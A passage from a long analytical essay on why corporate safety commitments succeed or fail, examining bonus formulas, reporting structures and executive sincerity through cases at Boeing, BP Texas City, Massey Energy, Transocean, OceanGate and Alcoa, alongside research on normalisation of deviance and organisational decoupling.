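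The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. In July 2026, it allowed the company to certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (Associated Press, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026), after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). As of November, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026). The Transportation Department's inspector general is auditing how well the FAA oversees manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

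Ortberg sees Boeing's cultural turnaround "gaining steam", according to Aviation Week's *Why Boeing's CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*. The FAA's decisions suggest that production quality has improved. The expert panel had doubted that mechanics trusted Speak Up, and the decisions are weaker evidence of whether they do now. Conditions on the factory floor are also becoming harder. In November, Boeing was raising output while its commercial division planned to cut 5% of its workforce, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

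### Why bad news thins out on its way up

Diane Vaughan studied this problem at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the remaining margin was sufficient and recommended flying again. Over time, they came to expect damage that the original design did not allow for. This was Vaughan's original case of the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers were following NASA's rules for handling risk and did not think they were gambling with lives.

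She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides information, even when nobody intends to conceal it. Before each launch, NASA held reviews at successively higher levels. Each level had to cover more of the shuttle than the one below, so it had less time for each part, and the engineers' doubts about the seals were reduced to a short statement that the risk was acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA's booster managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument, because the managers below them considered it settled.

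If four managers in a row each pass on 70% of the bad news they hear, about 24% reaches the top (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each may be acting reasonably, leaving something out because it seems minor or because somebody is already fixing it. Fear of the boss would lower the figure further.

Vaughan's account fits Boeing's violations of its removal procedure well, since they had continued for years without a disaster. It fits Macondo less closely because BP's team made several of its riskiest choices only once and in a hurry, with no similar earlier successes to make them seem normal.

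Executives who hear little bad news may also think too well of their own company. ISHN reported that in a telephone survey of 404 senior executives, published in 2007 in the magazine *Professional Safety*, 65.9% said their company's safety performance was better than that of others in its industry, and 5.8% said it was worse. They cannot all be right if their companies are typical, although safer companies may have been more willing to take part. Nearly half the respondents were chief financial officers, who deal more with budgets than with plant operations. Many based their answer on injury figures and compensation costs, which are poor measures of the risk of an explosion.

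One remedy is for executives to see the work for themselves. Reuters reported that Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, told a conference in November 2026 that leaders who rely solely on dashboards and reports "might get disconnected", because difficult information usually emerges first on the factory floor.

Executives who visit a site can still miss signs of a major accident. Managers from BP and Transocean were on the Deepwater Horizon the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. Their tour reached the drillers' cabin while the crew was puzzling over the pressure test. Hopkins's study of the visit found that the managers paid close attention to hazards such as falls and hand injuries but did not ask about the test result. Hopkins suggests that visiting executives pick one barrier against a major accident and ask the people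 in charge of it to show how they know it is working.

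## Bonuses and earnings pressure

A site's managers see executives a few times a year but work under a bonus formula all year. The formula gives each measure, such as cost, output or injuries, a weight, which is the share of the bonus that depends on it. Most formulas also set a threshold below which a measure earns nothing, a target that earns the intended amount, and a maximum beyond which improvement earns no more. To calculate the bonus, the company multiplies each measure's weight by its score (1 for hitting the target), adds up the results and multiplies the total by the target bonus.

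A manager has to consider how much this month's decisions will change each bonus measure before the year ends, as well as the weights that appear to rank the company's goals. Cutting overtime lowers costs almost at once. Replacing a corroded relief valve raises them just as quickly, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that probably would not have happened that year anyway.

### What a deferred repair is worth

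Suppose a manager has a $30,000 bonus, of which $15,000 depends on cost and $3,000 on safety. Deferring a repair increases the cost-based part of her bonus by 10%, or $1,500, but also raises that year's chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Even if a disaster would cost her the whole bonus, her expected loss is 0.001 × $30,000, or $30. The added risk would have to reach 5 percentage points before the expected loss matched the gain.

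By contrast, if a disaster would cost the company $1 billion, the extra risk costs it $1 million in expectation, probably far more than the repair. Taking back the manager's past bonuses after a disaster would hardly change her calculation, since losing ten years of them would raise her expected loss to only $300. Giving safety more weight in her bonus would not help either if the company measured safety by injury rates, which the repair barely affects.

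Tying part of the bonus to the repair itself would change her incentive. If any overdue safety-critical repair cost her half the safety part, she would lose $1,500 for certain and gain nothing by waiting. Real managers also have reasons beyond the bonus to make the repair. They don't want anyone to die, and they could lose their jobs or face prosecution. The example shows only that the original bonus works against those reasons.

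### Cost and safety at Texas City

BP ran a bonus scheme called the Variable Pay Plan at its Texas City refinery for several years before the 2005 explosion. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, "cost leadership" made up 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, and refining executives in London approved the payments. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate as OSHA defines it. That rate counts injuries that need stitches but leaves out deaths, so a death could not lower the bonus. BP's executives used a version that included deaths when they judged refineries.

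Managers also had performance contracts that affected their pay. The contracts gave most weight to financial results and cost cutting, and usually less than 20% to health, safety and the environment combined. They included measures of deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not of process safety.

BP could have included a process safety measure in bonuses and contracts, because the refinery's process safety staff already tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of process safety actions. None of these figures affected either. The site leader's "1,000 day goals", introduced in 2003, covered the injury rate from the start, and in 2004 he added a 25% cut in maintenance spending. He did not add a goal for completing process safety actions until early 2005, and nobody had reported on it by the time of the explosion.

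Paying bonuses for low injury rates may also have made problems harder to find. After the 2004 furnace fire, BP's own investigators concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes".

### Blankenship's pay at Massey

Massey Energy's directors negotiated Don Blankenship's pay with him individually. The company's *Definitive Proxy Statement*, which explained executive pay to shareholders, gives the pay measures for 2009, the last full year before the Upper Big Branch explosion. He had an annual cash bonus and a much larger set of awards whose value depended on Massey's share price.

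| Measure | Weight in annual bonus | Weight in share-linked awards |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest and taxes | 15% | 50% |
| Tons of coal produced and sold | 15% | 10% |
| Mining speed and productivity | 10% | 30% |
| Fulfilment of contracts | 15% | None |
| Fewer environmental violations | 10% | None |
| Fewer non-fatal injuries | 10% | 10% |
| Succession, staff retention and diversity | 25% | None |
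| **Earned for 2009** | **$1.28 million** | **$9.72 million** |

Earnings, output and speed made up 90% of the larger awards. One speed measure was how many feet a day Massey's longwalls advanced through the coal. The maximum on that measure was 25 feet, and the longwalls averaged 26.8.

The injury measure had a low weight but a very easy target. Blankenship earned the threshold amount if the injury rate did not rise, the target amount if it fell by 1%, and the maximum if it fell by 2%, so preventing more injuries after that added nothing to his pay. Massey reported a fall of 13.9%. The maximum annual bonus was two and a half times the target bonus. If that multiple also applied to each measure separately, the injury rate earned him $225,000, while Massey's earnings, which barely passed their threshold, earned him only about $70,000.

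WVIA (2010) reported twelve days after the explosion that, by Massey's account, 2009 was its best year ever on this measure. The improvement may not have been real, because Massey later revised its 2009 injury rate from 1.67 to 2.33. If the bonus used the lower figure, the 2008 rate must have been about 1.94, and the corrected 2009 rate was an increase. Massey may also have undercounted injuries in 2008, so the trend is uncertain. But the 40% correction is far larger than the 2% improvement that earned the maximum bonus.

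Massey tied a tenth of Blankenship's annual bonus to reducing environmental violations, which fell by 16%. The formula did not include violations of mine safety rules, although these could have been counted from inspectors' citations. According to Massey Energy's *Definitive Additional Materials* (2010), a set of slides for investors, the chief operating officer chaired the committee that was supposed to eliminate mine safety violations. His bonus formula did not include them either. The same slides listed the company's injury rate as 0.79 at the end of March 2010, five days before the mine exploded. That was less than half the rate the company had originally reported for 2009.

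Blankenship's contract for 2010, set out in a letter from the chair of the board's pay committee, raised his target bonus from $900,000 to $1.5 million (Foglesong, 2009). As before, results below the threshold would earn nothing.

### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Nine of the 11 men who died on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 worked for Transocean. In its April 2011 proxy statement, the company called 2010 the best year for safety in its history, by its own statistics, and reported safety bonuses for its executives. It soon apologised for the wording, according to EHS Today's *'Safest' Year Ever?*. Transocean had counted the deaths of its nine employees in the statistics, and its formula still produced a good score. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, incorrectly wrote that the statistics had ignored the 11 deaths.

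Cash flow made up 50% of the bonus at Transocean and safety 25%. Half of the safety part depended on the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. The other half depended on a score Transocean designed to measure how serious each incident could have been. Transocean (2011) told the Securities and Exchange Commission that an incident scored 1 point if it could have required first aid and 30 if it could have killed someone. Incidents involving contractors' employees did not count.

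The Deepwater Horizon scored 383 points that year. In a second letter, Transocean (2011) reported a total of 7,133 points for the Deepwater Horizon and its roughly 130 other rigs, so the Deepwater Horizon accounted for about 5% of the points. Lower scores were better, and the target was 38 points per 200,000 hours worked. The fleet scored 35.4, and would have scored about 33.5 without the Deepwater Horizon. With the same hours worked, another 69 employees would have had to die before the severity measure paid no bonus.

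Under the formula, executives would have received 115% of the target amount for safety. Steven Newman, the chief executive, recommended paying nothing for the injury-rate half. The directors agreed, which reduced the payout to 67.4% of the target. Newman received $139,378 for safety instead of $239,232. Because Transocean had missed its targets for cash flow and new rigs, the safety payment still made up more than a third of his total bonus, which Insurance Journal (2011) put at $374,062.

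The directors had been stricter in the two previous years, when fewer employees died.

| Year | Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | Employee deaths | Safety bonus, as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | 0% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | 0%, and no other bonus |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | 67.4% |

When the SEC asked about the difference, Transocean replied that the deaths in 2009 had occurred close together in time, in four different regions. For 2010, it pointed to better statistics across the fleet. Under its rules, a death "may override" the safety measure, so the directors decided each year whether it would. The table shows that the injury rate could improve every year while more people died. It does not show that safety was steadily declining, because deaths are few enough to vary by chance.

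### Boeing's new measures, and the return to finance

In 2023, financial results determined 75% of annual bonuses at Boeing. After a door plug blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024, the company reviewed the scheme and consulted shareholders. Fortune (2024) reported that operational measures covering only safety and quality would determine 60% of bonuses in the commercial aircraft unit. HRKatha, a trade site, listed the measures as employee safety, rework, completion of the work needed to deliver aircraft, and adherence to quality standards. Rework was relevant because the bolts securing the door plug went missing during a rivet repair.

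Annual bonuses are a small part of a chief executive's pay. Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, received no bonus for 2023, but Fortune (2024) valued his pay that year at $32.7 million, including stock grants worth $30 million.

The number of shares in Boeing's 2024 stock awards depends on free cash flow over three years, according to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, from the company's filings. But Boeing can cut the award by a quarter, or cancel it, if the company fails to complete two product safety goals on time. Good cash flow therefore can't make up for poor safety, as it could in a weighted formula. An executive who earns 200% for cash flow and zero for safety receives nothing, because the two scores are multiplied. How much this protects passengers depends on how demanding the two goals are.

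Boeing soon shifted its annual bonus back towards financial performance. A Reuters story carried by the radio station 93.9 The Game (2025) reported that 80% of bonuses depended on the company's financial performance and the other 20% on safety, quality and programme execution. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) says that a single company-wide score has set bonuses for top executives and much of the workforce since 2025. The stock award terms that Boeing (2026) filed in April also use free cash flow as the measure.

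Boeing's cash flow now reflects defects that inspectors find, since Boeing gets paid when it delivers aircraft and the FAA can hold up deliveries. It is less affected by defects that nobody notices, such as a missing bolt, because Boeing can still deliver the aircraft on time. A company-wide score also weakens each employee's incentive, because a mechanic in Renton has much less influence on Boeing's overall results than on rework in one factory.

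### Paying for process safety work

In *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen argue that hazardous companies should stop using injury rates to reward safety in general and, if they pay bonuses at all, should reward work that controls major hazards. Disasters are so rare that a manager who neglects equipment will usually get through the year without one, so a bonus for avoiding disaster mostly rewards luck. Inspections, relief valve tests and repairs happen often enough to measure within a year, and a manager can decide to do them.

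BP has since shown that executives can receive regular figures of this kind. In a review of BP's response to Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board described quarterly reports on inspections, tests and major accident risk assessments, and concluded that the company was using its process safety indicators to improve its refining business.

The obvious objection to safety bonuses is that people game any measure that affects their pay. A manager with a target for completing safety actions can do the easy ones first, split one large job into three, or sign off a test that nobody ran. Rewarding low leak counts discourages people from reporting leaks, and rewarding reports encourages them to file many trivial ones. At Transocean, managers on the rigs prepared the incident reports used to calculate the severity scores, although the company reviewed the reports.

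The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in general terms in 1991. When a job combines a task that is easy to measure with one that is hard to measure, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. An employer may then do better to pay a fixed salary. If a tenth of the invented manager's bonus depended on costs, instead of half, her gain from deferring the repair would fall to $300, and the change would not require a new safety measure that she could game.

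Bonuses are easier to audit when they reward process safety work rather than low injury rates. An auditor can pick a valve from the list and test it, but cannot easily find a cut that a worker bandaged at home. The auditor's bonus should not depend on the result. Hopkins and Maslen base their case on reasoning and company examples, which cannot show how much a better bonus formula reduces the number of major accidents.

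### Pressure from investors and lenders

A chief executive would still face investors' expectations if the bonus formula changed. Stock analysts publish earnings forecasts, and a company's share price may drop if its earnings fall slightly short. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested whether companies' efforts to avoid this endanger employees. They compared analysts' forecasts with injury records that OSHA collected from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2011.

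Companies that exactly met or just beat their earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one employee in 24 was injured or became ill each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. Companies that met or just beat forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending. The link with injuries was stronger where unions had less presence and where insurance premiums depended less on injury claims.

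A busy year could raise both earnings and injuries without any pressure from analysts. This explanation is less likely because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries, though they were presumably at least as busy. The study still infers pressure from the result, since it cannot observe a chief executive deciding to cut training to raise earnings per share.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw used US government injury data and found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and declined when it received extra cash. Badly run companies might both borrow more and injure more people, so the researchers also looked for changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety, such as those from a temporary tax break in 2004 that made it cheaper for American multinationals to bring home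 foreign profits. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, which suggests that saving money on safety was often bad for shareholders too.

Injury rates may depend less on debt than on who is demanding results. In a 2021 study, Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak found that injury rates fell substantially, and stayed lower, after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. Such buyouts usually add debt, so given the earlier findings, one would expect more injuries. Injuries may have fallen because the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, or the new owners may just have managed them better.

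BP was not short of money, so its cuts at Texas City look more like an effort to meet a promised target than a response to financial strain. However, these studies count injuries to individuals, not explosions. If a company speeds up work to reach an earnings forecast, the extra injuries appear in the same year's records. But BP made its deepest cuts at Texas City in 1999, and the refinery exploded in 2005. A study that compares each year's earnings with that year's injuries would miss a six-year delay.

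## Whether an executive's sincerity makes a difference

Whether a chief executive sincerely promises to put safety first is a separate question from whether the company has mechanisms to carry out the promise. John Browne apparently believed that BP was managing process safety, but BP had few mechanisms for doing so. Two other cases for comparison are Stockton Rush of OceanGate, who died in his own submersible, and Paul O'Neill, who made worker safety his first priority at the aluminium producer Alcoa.

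| Chief executive | Did he believe what he said about safety? | Did mechanisms carry it to the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Don Blankenship, Massey Energy | Disputed | Few, and weak |
| John Browne, BP | Apparently | Few for process safety |
| Stockton Rush, OceanGate | Apparently, about his own vessel | No |
| Paul O'Neill, Alcoa | Apparently | Yes, for injuries to workers |

The table has no indifferent executive with strong mechanisms. Such an executive would have little reason to build them, so the mechanisms would have to come from a predecessor or from outside the company.

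### Blankenship's state of mind on trial

Investigators can usually only guess what an executive privately thought. The jurors who tried Blankenship in 2015 had better evidence. They heard 18 of the phone calls he had secretly recorded in his office in 2009, the year before the Upper Big Branch mine exploded.

A federal grand jury indicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, in November 2014. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to break mine safety standards and obstruct inspectors, and of lying to investors and financial regulators about safety after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. One of the disputed statements, which Massey made to shareholders, was "We do not condone any violations of MSHA regulations" (WV MetroNews, 2015).

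Blankenship wondered in one call whether "we'd blow ourselves up" without federal inspectors and admitted that "we do some dumb things", according to the broadcaster KSL. Insurance Journal noted that he had routinely criticised the same inspectors in public for obstructing production. In other calls he said that black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, was not worth the effort regulators put into it, and that mentioning safety in a news release was "a chance to do some propaganda".

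Blankenship also discussed a confidential memo from June 2009 by Stephanie Ojeda, a Massey lawyer. It summarised warnings from Bill Ross, a ventilation expert who had joined Massey from the federal government. Ross thought the attitude at many Massey mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". According to the West Virginia Press Association, prosecutors said in an opening statement that Blankenship called the memo "worse than a Charleston Gazette article". He wanted to keep it confidential because it would be a terrible document to have in a lawsuit after a fatal accident.

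Prosecutors described Blankenship as a micromanager who ran Massey as a "lawless enterprise", according to WGBH's *Former Coal CEO Blankenship Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Mine Disaster Case* (2015). Their main witness was Chris Blanchard, who had run Upper Big Branch and testified under a cooperation agreement. He said Blankenship thought it cheaper to break safety laws and pay the fines than to comply. But during nearly five days of questioning by the defence, Blanchard said he had not conspired with Blankenship to break the law.

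The defence portrayed Blankenship as a tough boss who did not run the mine himself and had tried to reduce violations. It called no witnesses. His lawyer William Taylor argued that running a company at the time of a disaster did not make Blankenship a criminal, The Columbian reported.

The calls make it hard to argue that Blankenship misunderstood the hazard, since he knew that a mine could explode and that inspectors helped prevent explosions. They do not show him ordering anyone to break the law.

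The jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey Energy's former chief executive, of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the other charges. The judge imposed the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. By acquitting him of lying to investors, the jury left open whether he believed Massey's statements about safety.

Blankenship argued on appeal that the jury could have convicted him even if it thought he wanted to reduce the hazards at the mine. Writing for the appeals court in *US v. Donald Blankenship*, Wynn (2017) saw nothing wrong with that, because a mine operator who fails to act on repeated warnings is criminally liable "regardless of whether the operator subjectively wanted the violations to continue". The judge compared this to knowingly driving a car with broken brakes, which is a crime even if the driver wishes nobody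 harm.

Inspectors found 549 violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of them. Employees warned him that the mine had too few workers to comply with the rules. Massey still cut staff less than two months before the explosion, and Wynn noted that Blankenship would have had to approve the decision.

### The interviews that jurors never heard

After the trial, prosecutors gave Blankenship documents they should have disclosed beforehand, including notes of interviews with five Massey employees who had worked closely with him and did not testify. Steve Sears, who oversaw sales, said Blankenship pushed safety more than any other chief executive in the industry. Mark Clemens, a senior vice-president, said Blankenship had ordered an audit after MSHA found that Massey was not reporting all its accidents. Ojeda thought Blankenship was looking to Ross for solutions.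 Charlie Bearse, who ran a group of mines, called him "very aggressive and in your face" but said that "safety was implied".

Prosecutors had also withheld emails in which MSHA employees expressed hatred of Blankenship, one of them in violent language. Nearly all of the emails were written after the explosion.

In 2019 a magistrate judge recommended throwing out Blankenship's conviction, according to the West Virginia Record's *U.S. Supreme Court refuses to hear Blankenship's conviction appeal*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused in January 2020, and an appeals court upheld that decision in December 2021. Both courts accepted that prosecutors had improperly withheld the documents, but saw no reasonable probability that having them would have changed the verdict. Blankenship already knew what his colleagues thought, and he had listed four of the five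 as possible witnesses but chosen not to call them. None of the MSHA employees who wrote the hostile emails had testified. The Independent's *Supreme Court leaves Don Blankenship conviction in place* (2022) reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2022.

The five employees had reasons to defend a company they had helped to run, just as Blanchard had reasons to satisfy the prosecutors. But if the employees were right that Blankenship cared about safety, Bearse's phrase would explain much about Upper Big Branch. Headquarters asked managers there for production figures all day but expected them to infer that safety mattered. With these arrangements in place, the mine would have run in much the same way even if Blankenship was sincere.

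His sincerity could still have mattered for the decisions that did reach him, such as the staff cut. He had the information and the authority to refuse it, and a chief executive who ranked safety first would have done so.

### Stockton Rush and the Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, who ran OceanGate, had a better reason than most executives to want his equipment to work, because he piloted it himself. The company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In June 2023 the hull imploded during a dive, killing Rush and the four people with him.

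In August 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard announced the findings of a two-year investigation in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators concluded that Rush had ignored safety warnings and that the accident was preventable. They said his negligence had contributed to four deaths and that he might have faced criminal charges if he had survived.

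Investigators found large differences between OceanGate's written safety procedures and what the company did (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). No independent party had reviewed the Titan, although such reviews were standard practice. When money ran short in 2023, OceanGate stored the vessel outdoors over the Canadian winter, and changes in temperature weakened the hull, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. Sensors had recorded a loud bang and a change in the strain on the hull after a dive in 2022, but OceanGate kept using the vessel.

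Employees could not make up for these omissions because, according to investigators quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*, Rush controlled every part of the company's operations and engineering. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, told Rush he had serious concerns about the Titan. Rush replied that "there has to be some confidence in senior management", according to the meeting transcript in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, and investigators concluded that the company used such firings, and the threat of more, to stop people from raising safety concerns.

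Rush's presence on board is strong evidence that he thought the Titan was safe enough, but weaker evidence that he put safety first. In a 2022 interview he said that at some point safety is "pure waste", and he saw industry certification as an obstacle to innovation. His confidence in the vessel may have made the company more dangerous. An executive who is already sure that a vessel is safe has little reason to pay for another test, and may see an employee who asks for one as disloyal.

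This casts doubt on a common proposal to make executives careful by exposing them personally to the risk. The proposal works only if they know how large the risk is. Rush could have learned more about the risk from the independent reviewers and worried engineers whose advice he rejected.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa in 1987 and told investors that he intended to make it the safest company in America, with a goal of zero injuries. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), whenever a worker was hurt, the head of that business unit had to tell O'Neill within 24 hours and give him a plan to prevent it from happening again.

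To meet that deadline, a unit head had to hear from vice-presidents almost immediately. The vice-presidents needed quick reports from plant managers, who needed supervisors to speak up and workers to suggest remedies. Every level of the company therefore had to create a way to report bad news. According to Duhigg, the company promoted only managers who embraced the system. O'Neill later recalled telling managers to repair hazards at once instead of waiting for money in the budget, and giving workers his home phone number so they could call him if managers didn't.

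In 1996 O'Neill showed how much the rule mattered to him. At Alcoa's annual meeting, a Benedictine nun accused the company of misrepresenting conditions at its plants in Mexico, and O'Neill sent people to investigate. They learned that fumes had made workers ill at one plant. Local managers had installed ventilation, but Robert Barton, the senior executive responsible, had not reported the illnesses to headquarters. O'Neill dismissed him, although Barton had been with Alcoa for years and ran a growing business.

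Alcoa's rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work fell 89%, from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.2 in 2000. Some of this decline was probably part of a wider trend, since the comparable rate for American private industry fell by roughly 40% between 1992 and 2000, but Alcoa's rate fell much faster.

A company can lower its lost-workday injury rate by giving injured workers light duties so that they don't miss a day. The rate is also a poor measure of illnesses that develop slowly. After Alcoa installed new equipment at its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia in 1996, workers and neighbours complained that its emissions were making them sick, and a committee of the state parliament investigated. Injury rates measure personal safety, so O'Neill's success in lowering Alcoa's rate does not show that the company controlled its risk of a major explosion equally well. Reporting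 every injury could have drawn attention to some process hazards, but BP's injury rates also improved before the Texas City explosion.

The dismissal is ambiguous too. It showed the other executives that hiding an injury could end their careers, but O'Neill learned about the fumes from a shareholder, nine years after he took over, because his own reporting system had missed them.

O'Neill changed the reporting rule, the promotions and the message all at once, so the case cannot show how much his belief contributed by itself. A cynical chief executive could have copied the 24-hour rule, but it is harder to imagine one dismissing a successful executive over illnesses from which the workers had already recovered. The period after O'Neill left is more informative, because the arrangements evidently continued without the man who had believed in them. Duhigg reports that in 2010, a decade after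 his departure, 82% of Alcoa's sites lost no days to injury, close to the company's best result.

### When managers visited the wards

Executives who want to show commitment often visit frontline workers. Tucker and Singer (2013) tested such visits in a randomised experiment in American hospitals (*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*), which provides much stronger evidence than any single company can.

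Researchers randomly chose 92 hospitals for a safety survey and 24 of those to run an 18-month programme. Chief executives and other senior managers spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching people work in an area such as an emergency department or intensive care unit. They also held meetings where staff could describe safety problems, and then decided with local managers what to do about them. Twenty hospitals finished the programme. On average, hospitals identified 19 problems in each area and acted on 11.

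Before and after the programme, nurses rated whether safety and quality were improving on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in areas that took part and stayed at 3.8 in similar areas of the control hospitals. After allowing for differences in size, finances and starting scores, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered the nurses' ratings by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

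Results at individual hospitals varied widely around the average. At one hospital, managers saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in and moved it to a larger space. The rating there rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In another hospital's emergency department, staff described long waits for laboratory results, then spent the rest of the meeting scoring their problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions. They solved none of the problems, and the rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. A safety officer at a third hospital said that raising awareness without resolving anything "becomes a bone of contention".

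Ratings rose more where senior managers took personal responsibility for a larger share of the problems. In Tucker and Singer's model, an area that assigned every problem to a senior manager would gain 0.79 points more than one that assigned none. They attribute this gain to an increase of only 23 percentage points in the share assigned to senior managers, but they appear to have misread their own model. More visits did not help and, if anything, went with slightly lower ratings.

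Ratings also rose more where staff concentrated on easy problems, and solving the most serious ones made no detectable difference. This result could mislead managers in a hazardous industry, because while nurses notice a better medication room within days, refinery workers might never notice that a new flare had prevented an explosion. A manager at Texas City could have raised the ratings by fixing only easy problems, without replacing the blowdown drum.

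The researchers randomised only the programme as a whole. Hospitals chose which problems to solve and whom to put in charge, so better-run areas may have done both more effectively. The researchers also had no measure of harm to patients, because the hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. But the experiment shows that senior managers can do everything that visible commitment seems to require and still leave staff with a worse impression.

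### Leadership or structure

Many safety professionals would reply that those managers were not leading well. Guidance for companies usually starts with leadership. OSHA's recommended practices for safety programmes list it first, as did the Baker panel's recommendations to BP.

There is a good argument that commitment has to come before mechanisms. Only senior executives can change budgets, bonus formulas and reporting lines for a whole company, so at least one of them has to want a mechanism before it can exist. They can also remove one. BP broke up Amoco's central process safety group after the merger, and Massey stopped keeping its list of mines that complied with the S-1 safety manual. Executives also have to enforce the mechanisms they keep. Alcoa's 24-hour rule would have meant much less if O'Neill had excused Barton. The surveys of Canadian organisations also support this argument,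 since injuries were less common where senior managers thought their chief executive was committed to safety.

Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known account of how leaders exert this influence. He argued that they establish a culture mainly through what they regularly measure and control, how they react to crises, and whom they reward and promote. In his view, speeches and written values only reinforce these choices.

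In *Organising for Safety: How Structure Creates Culture* (2019), Andrew Hopkins treats an organisation's culture as the way its people habitually do things, and argues that its structure largely determines those habits. By this reasoning, BP engineers who gave way to commercial managers would have learned to hold firm if they had reported through a separate line, even without a change of heart. A company that wants a better culture should therefore reorganise first and expect attitudes to follow.

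A reporting line can outlast a chief executive, and Browne left four months after promising that he had got the message. Outsiders can also check a reporting line more easily than a belief. But Hopkins's argument doesn't explain what would lead someone to reorganise in the first place. At BP that happened under a new chief executive, after 11 deaths and an enormous oil spill. Reorganising may also leave much of the old behaviour in place, as it did at Boeing.

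Neither position predicts that a sincere executive without mechanisms will make a company safe, and both can explain Alcoa. They disagree mainly about what happens after a committed leader leaves. Safety should deteriorate under a less committed successor if leadership matters most, but stay roughly the same if good structures matter more. Alcoa's record in 2010 favours structure, although O'Neill's successors may have shared his priorities.

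### Talk that replaces action

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson offers a less hopeful explanation of safety promises. *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) starts from the fact that companies cannot meet all the demands made on them. Investors want higher earnings, customers want deliveries, and regulators and families want fewer deaths. A company can satisfy one group with what it does and another with what it says.

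Brunsson argues that talking about an action can make it less likely, because the talk relieves the pressure to act. A journalist who has heard the chief executive promise to put safety first may stop asking how many people work on the dusting crew. This can happen even when the executive is sincere. One department can write the promise while another sets the production target, and both can do their jobs conscientiously.

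The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate, and then keep those policies from affecting their daily work. Researchers call this separation decoupling. In 2001, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a clear example among large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Many did not carry out the plans, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

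Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) added that a company can carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. A long-serving employee at Massey had never heard of the company's S-1 manual. BP's staff at Texas City, by contrast, did carry out their programme of observing how people worked, but it had little to do with the risk of an explosion. An auditor who checked only whether people followed the policy would have found the problem at Massey but missed the one at BP.

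Brunsson's theory fits Blankenship's remark about propaganda very well but fits Rush poorly, since he openly disparaged the safety rules that outsiders wanted him to follow. The theory can also accommodate almost any outcome. If a company acts on its promises, one can conclude afterward that they were not a substitute for action, and if it does nothing, that they were. To test the theory, researchers would have to find out whether companies did less about a hazard after talking about it than they would have done otherwise.

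### Talk that binds the speaker

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend some of this talk in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about companies' claims of social responsibility. They argue that a gap between words and deeds can be useful, because people often need to describe a better practice before they can adopt it. A company that is allowed to announce only what it has already achieved will aim low. Once it announces a higher standard, employees and critics can quote the announcement to managers, who may find it easier to comply than to explain why they haven't.

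Ross's memo on hazard elimination shows the beginning of this process at Massey. The company had said it was serious about removing hazards, so he could ask when it would start. But he had no power to insist on an answer, and the mine exploded three months later.

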